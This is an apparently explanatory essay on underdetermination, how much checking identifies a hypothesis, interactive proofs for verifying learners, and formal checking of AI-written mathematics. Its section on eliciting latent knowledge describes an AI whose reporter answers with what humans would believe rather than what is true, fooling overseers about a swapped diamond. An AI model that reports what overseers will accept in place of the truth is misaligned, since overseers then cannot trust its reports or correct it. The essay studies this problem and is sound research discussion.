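Philosophers of science have a similar debate about *underdetermination*, the idea that evidence may not determine which theory to believe. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), W. V. O. Quine considered whether every scientific theory has a rival that contradicts it but makes the same observable predictions. A rival that only renamed "electron" and "molecule" wouldn't count, because it would be the same theory in different words. Quine left the question open. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, notes that there has been surprisingly little work on proving or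 refuting the claim.

In a famous example from 1980, Bas van Fraassen noted that Newton's laws predict the same relative motions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction. Newton believed that it was at rest, but no observation from inside the universe could support him. Even an experimenter who could push any object anywhere would learn nothing about whether the universe was moving. Van Fraassen holds that science aims only for theories that are right about everything observable, and a theory can meet this aim even if it has rivals that make the same predictions. Many readers wrongly take him to be arguing that such rivals force science to lower its ambitions.

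In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied that what counts as observable changes as scientists develop new instruments and methods. Theories also make predictions only in combination with background assumptions, which change too. So two theories that are equivalent today may make different predictions later. The two accounts of the lamp are equivalent only until someone finds a way to see the coin. They also argued that evidence can support one theory more than another even when both have the same observable consequences, for example if one follows from a broader theory that has passed other tests.

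This reply is convincing against the claim that equivalence is always permanent, but some cases may still be permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two rejoinders. One is to compare entire systems of belief, including all background assumptions, which leaves no outside assumptions that could change. The other is that a theory might always have some equivalent rival, even if not always the same one.

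John Earman gave a stronger counterexample in 1993. General relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, even one who lived forever and had a better telescope, because under the theory no signal from the places that differ could reach the observer.

It is less clear how common such cases are. André Kukla proposed recipes that produce a rival for any theory, such as the claim that the theory is true only when someone is looking. Kyle Stanford objects that this is ordinary scepticism, which is no more a problem for science than for any other knowledge. Many philosophers won't give up a well-supported theory until someone produces a serious rival, and the convincing examples so far come mostly from highly mathematical physics.

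### Which rivals an agent can eliminate

Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes theories that fit the same existing data from theories that share all their observable consequences. An agent may be able to eliminate a rival of the first kind by producing an observation on which the two theories disagree. For example, an agent that can set X can test "X causes Y" against "Y causes X". An astronomer who can't move the objects under study may be unable to distinguish them until a new instrument or a natural event provides the observation an experiment would have.

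Even then, the result counts against a theory only in combination with other assumptions. In the nineteenth century, Foucault found that light travels faster in air than in water. Physicists who thought light was a stream of particles had predicted the opposite. Pierre Duhem pointed out that the result showed only that at least one of their assumptions was wrong. Similarly, setting X by hand reveals X's effect on Y only if the method of setting it doesn't affect Y in another way. For example, patients may feel better because they took a pill, even if the drug in it did nothing. Researchers can test for this by giving some patients a dummy pill, but that test also relies on assumptions.

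An agent may also fail to run the right experiment because it hasn't thought of the rival hypothesis. Stanford argues that this has happened repeatedly in science. The evidence that supported Newton's mechanics also supported the later theories that replaced it, but nobody had yet conceived of them. He thinks unconceived rivals are a more serious threat than theories that no evidence could ever tell apart, though he accepts that the historical record is fallible evidence for this threat.

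As with rewards, a rival hypothesis that the agent hasn't ruled out matters only if it would lead to a different decision. Nobody needs to know the absolute speed of Newton's universe, because every action has the same observable results at any speed. The spam filter that can't ask also has two hypotheses it can't tell apart, but if it chooses the wrong one, it misclassifies every email.

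## How much outside checking is enough

When an agent can't run the experiment that would separate two hypotheses, someone else may be able to check some of its answers. The amount of checking needed to identify the true hypothesis depends on how many rival hypotheses remain, how often they give wrong answers, and whether the checker's mistakes follow a pattern.

### Counting labels

A correct yes-or-no label gives at most one bit of information. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and therefore at least ten labels. Ten are enough only if each one rules out about half of the remaining hypotheses. If either a labelling or its negation is entirely right, a single reliable label is enough to tell which, because the two give opposite answers to every question.

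People usually label random cases rather than the most informative ones. Suppose every wrong hypothesis gives the wrong answer in at least 10% of cases. It then has at most a 90% chance of surviving one random label, and at most a 0.9ⁿ chance of surviving n of them. The chance that any of the 999 wrong hypotheses survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

999 × 0.9ⁿ

This falls just below 5% at n = 94, so 94 labels are enough to eliminate all 999 wrong hypotheses with 95% confidence. A million hypotheses would need only 160 labels. But if the wrong hypotheses might err in as few as 1% of cases, even 1,000 hypotheses would need 986 labels. The number of labels needed therefore depends more on how often the wrong hypotheses err than on how many there are.

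For infinite classes, the *VC dimension* d takes over the role of the number of hypotheses. It is the largest number of cases for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. Zhao cites the standard result that if some hypothesis in the class is perfect, the number of labels needed grows at most in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the error rate the learner will accept and δ is the chance of failure. If d is infinite, no fixed number of labels is enough for every source of cases.

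These figures describe what the labels determine, but a learner may not make full use of the labels. In *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026), four language models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples that fitted only one concept. The models often predicted new labels accurately but described the concept wrongly, typically by including irrelevant attributes.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Now suppose the checker is wrong 30% of the time, at random and independently on each occasion. Each verdict then gives at most

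1 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.12 bits

Getting the 10 bits takes at least 84 noisy verdicts, compared with at least ten perfect labels. More checks can make up for the noise. If the checker judges the same case 31 times, the majority verdict is right 99% of the time. For the 1,000 hypotheses and randomly chosen cases, a standard bound shows that about 1,200 verdicts are enough if the learner picks the hypothesis that agrees with the most verdicts.

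If the checker is instead always wrong about the same 30% of cases, repeating a check gives the same answer. Suppose one of the 1,000 hypotheses is "whatever the checker would say". It matches every verdict, while the true hypothesis has a 0.08% chance of matching the verdicts on 20 random cases. A learner that trusts the checker will therefore reject the true hypothesis, and further checks will make it more confident in the wrong one.

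A different source of information can expose such an error only if it is right about some cases the checker gets wrong.

### What is true and what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a learning problem with this kind of systematic error. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by choosing action sequences too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and people approve or reject a plan based on the forecast. They would approve a plan that swapped the diamond for a convincing fake.

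To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must have taken the swap into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an addition to the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can supply reliable labels only for cases they understand, and at least two reporters would answer all of those correctly. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into an answer. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer. The two have the same training loss and disagree only when a person would be fooled. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the simulator reproduces it and gets the lower loss.

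Training might find the translator anyway, which is the hope behind easy-to-hard training. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can imagine a plausible failure.

The first proposals improve the labels. One person could operate the vault, try to fool another, and then label the result. This penalises a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that simulates an extremely careful observer, who considers every trick a person could think of, would still fit the labels. It would miss an attack that relied on an unknown property of transistors.

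AI assistants could help people label harder cases by teaching them more about the world. However, training a network on new knowledge may take fewer resources than explaining that knowledge to people. If resources are limited, the predictor might always contain knowledge that the people labelling its plans lack.

People could also search for the model of the world that best predicts the videos and adopt it as their own. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond was safe.

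Christiano and colleagues then consider adding a penalty to the loss, to favour the translator when both reporters fit the labels equally well:

| What the penalty discourages | Why the translator might win | How the simulator might win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a dictionary of concepts, not a whole model of a person | The predictor's concepts may be so unfamiliar that the dictionary is longer than the model |
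| Long calculations | It can reuse the predictor's work | Working out what a person would believe may be quick |
| Waiting for the predictor's later results | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | If a thief tampers first and steals only if nobody will notice, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Working with many different predictors | Its dictionary fits only one predictor | It can memorise that predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
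| Inconsistent answers to related cases | True answers are consistent | It can work out which answers will look consistent |

They are most hopeful about limiting calculation time, especially together with consistency checks, because keeping a false story consistent across many cases might take more calculation than reporting the truth. They haven't proved this.

Each improvement to the labels rules out one bad reporter. But the new labels still come from someone's understanding of the vault, and a reporter that simulates that understanding will fit them. The penalties work like a prior, so they can favour the translator only if it is simpler, faster or more consistent than every such simulator. The counterexamples show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but not how often the methods would fail in practice. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists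 at about 50%.

### When a weak checker can test a strong learner

A learner can sometimes help with the checking even though the checker doesn't trust it. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that proposes a hypothesis and tries to convince a checker that the hypothesis is close to the best in some class. The checker should nearly always be convinced by an honest learner and almost never by a dishonest one, however much computing power the dishonest learner has.

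If the class is known to contain a perfect hypothesis, the checker doesn't need the learner's help. It tests the proposed hypothesis on some labelled cases and rejects it if there are too many errors. A couple of hundred cases can distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 15%, whatever the size of the class, but finding a good hypothesis takes more cases as the VC dimension grows.

Checking is harder if even the best hypothesis makes mistakes. The checker can find out that a proposal is wrong 15% of the time, but not whether another hypothesis in the class would do better.

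For some classes, the learner can prove that no hypothesis does much better than the one it proposes. Suppose a clinic diagnoses a disease whenever a blood reading is above some cutoff, and the learner proposes a cutoff of 50. If 10% of patients are ill with readings below 50 and another 10% are healthy with readings above 50, the cutoff is wrong for 20% of patients. Any lower cutoff still misdiagnoses all the healthy patients above 50, and any higher cutoff still misses all the ill patients below 50, so every cutoff is wrong for at least 10%. The checker needs only enough cases to confirm the two 10% figures, which show that the proposal makes at most twice as many errors as the best cutoff.

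Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to d separate cutoffs, each for its own range of data. Learning them takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d, while checking takes a number roughly proportional to √d. For 10,000 cutoffs, that means about 10,000 samples to learn and 100 to check, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Checking takes fewer samples because it tests whether the overall pattern of errors matches the learner's claims, instead of measuring the errors around each cutoff separately. Without the learner's help, estimating how well the best hypothesis does would take nearly as many samples as learning.

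They also cover a broad class that includes the parity functions. Here the learner can ask for the label of any input it chooses, while the checker sees only random labelled examples. The checker sends the learner a list of inputs to look up, including some whose labels the checker already has. The learner can't tell which these are, so it risks getting caught if it lies.

These savings aren't always available. Goldwasser and colleagues construct another class for which checking takes about as many samples as learning, no matter what the learner says.

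The checker also needs correct labels of its own. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a proof to show that an AI system's design fits what people want before switching it on, without having to specify what that is. But if the checker's examples recorded what people approved of after watching a misleading video, the proof would show only that the design fitted those approvals.

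### Five levels of feedback

Zhao's five levels rank tasks by the feedback a learner gets. At Level 0, the learner gets no feedback, because rival hypotheses produce the same observations. At Level 1, the environment changes in response to the learner, as when websites adapt to a search engine's ranking rules. At Level 2, feedback is noisy, as in spam detection. At Level 3, the learner may discover errors but gets no confirmation that an answer is correct. At Level 4, the learner can check every output immediately and with certainty.

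Zhao's advice to identify the kind of feedback before building a bigger model is sensible, but the halting problem, which Zhao puts at Level 0, fits Level 3 better. A learner that guesses "it runs for ever" until the program stops is eventually right about every program, although it never gets confirmation that a program runs for ever. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) likewise gives the halting problem a score of 1 on a scale that counts the successive limits a method needs to reach the answer. Zhao also reports that automated tools settled whether each of 2,057 programs in a 2025 competition would stop, which would be impossible if no observation or analysis could distinguish programs that stop from programs that don't.

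A hypothesis that is too broad can fit every true example forever, so Zhao's claim that a wrong hypothesis can't survive indefinitely at Level 3 holds only for hypotheses that leave out some true items. The order of the levels is also doubtful, because about 1,200 noisy verdicts are enough to choose among the 1,000 hypotheses at Level 2, while at Level 3 there may be no number of true examples that is enough.

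The levels also don't record which cases the feedback covers. In the vault example, people can answer immediately and correctly for simple plans, but they have no reliable feedback on tampering they can't detect. Zhao accepts that a task can involve several levels, but someone who looked only at the labelled cases would put the vault at Level 4.

It is more useful to ask what remains uncertain after an answer passes a check:

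| Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|
| Random labels | Hypotheses that are rarely wrong, or wrong only where nobody can supply a label |
| Tests that can only refute | Faults that the tests didn't trigger (a bug affecting 1% of inputs has a 5% chance of surviving 300 random tests) |
| Interactive proof of the kind used for cutoffs | Whether the checker's labels are correct, and whether another hypothesis makes fewer errors (though not fewer than half as many) |
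| Formal proof | Whether the formal statement says what its author meant |

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program can check that every step follows from earlier steps. The proof covers every case, including those nobody would have thought to test.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in computer science. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results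 have Lean proofs.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that counts only the problems people had found.

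Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. As of late November, no news outlet seems to have reported independent confirmation of any individual manuscript. The lack of reported confirmation is weak evidence against the manuscripts, because experts usually need months or years to review a major result.

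Checking a random sample would give a quicker estimate of the overall error rate. If experts thoroughly checked 29 random manuscripts and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all the manuscripts were faulty. But they still wouldn't know whether the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was faulty.

Zhao predicted that progress on theorem proving would be reliable because a computer can check every formal proof, and the Lean proofs in the release fit that prediction. They also count against Zhao's claim that systems trained on statistical patterns can't prove theorems. An unreliable model can still find a proof if a separate program rejects its mistakes.

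Lean checks the formal statement, which may differ from what the author meant. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which don't include negative numbers, so a theorem that looks familiar might mean something unexpected. A formal theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other, in which case it applies to nothing. To rule out these problems, someone has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

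A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it is supposed to verify. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a deliberately incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to translate the argument into Lean, the model produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the proof because the theorem is true, even though the original argument was wrong.

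They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, which would settle one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mint reports that OpenAI's model found the proof in about 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it took another 17. The written proof bounds the derivatives of one quantity using derivatives of another that are up to four orders higher. The Lean version is weaker because it allows derivatives up to five orders higher, and its proof uses a different calculation.

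Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but argue that it still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to mathematicians who want to use one of the written proof's intermediate results, because Lean may have verified only a weaker version of that result.

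Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical writing into a formal language is, in the worst case, harder than the halting problem, because a program would have to resolve every ambiguity in the text. In practice, an expert can often tell whether a short formal statement means what it should, but comparing every step of a long written proof with thousands of lines of code is much more work.

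Outsiders cannot perform any of these checks if the developer withholds the proof. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.
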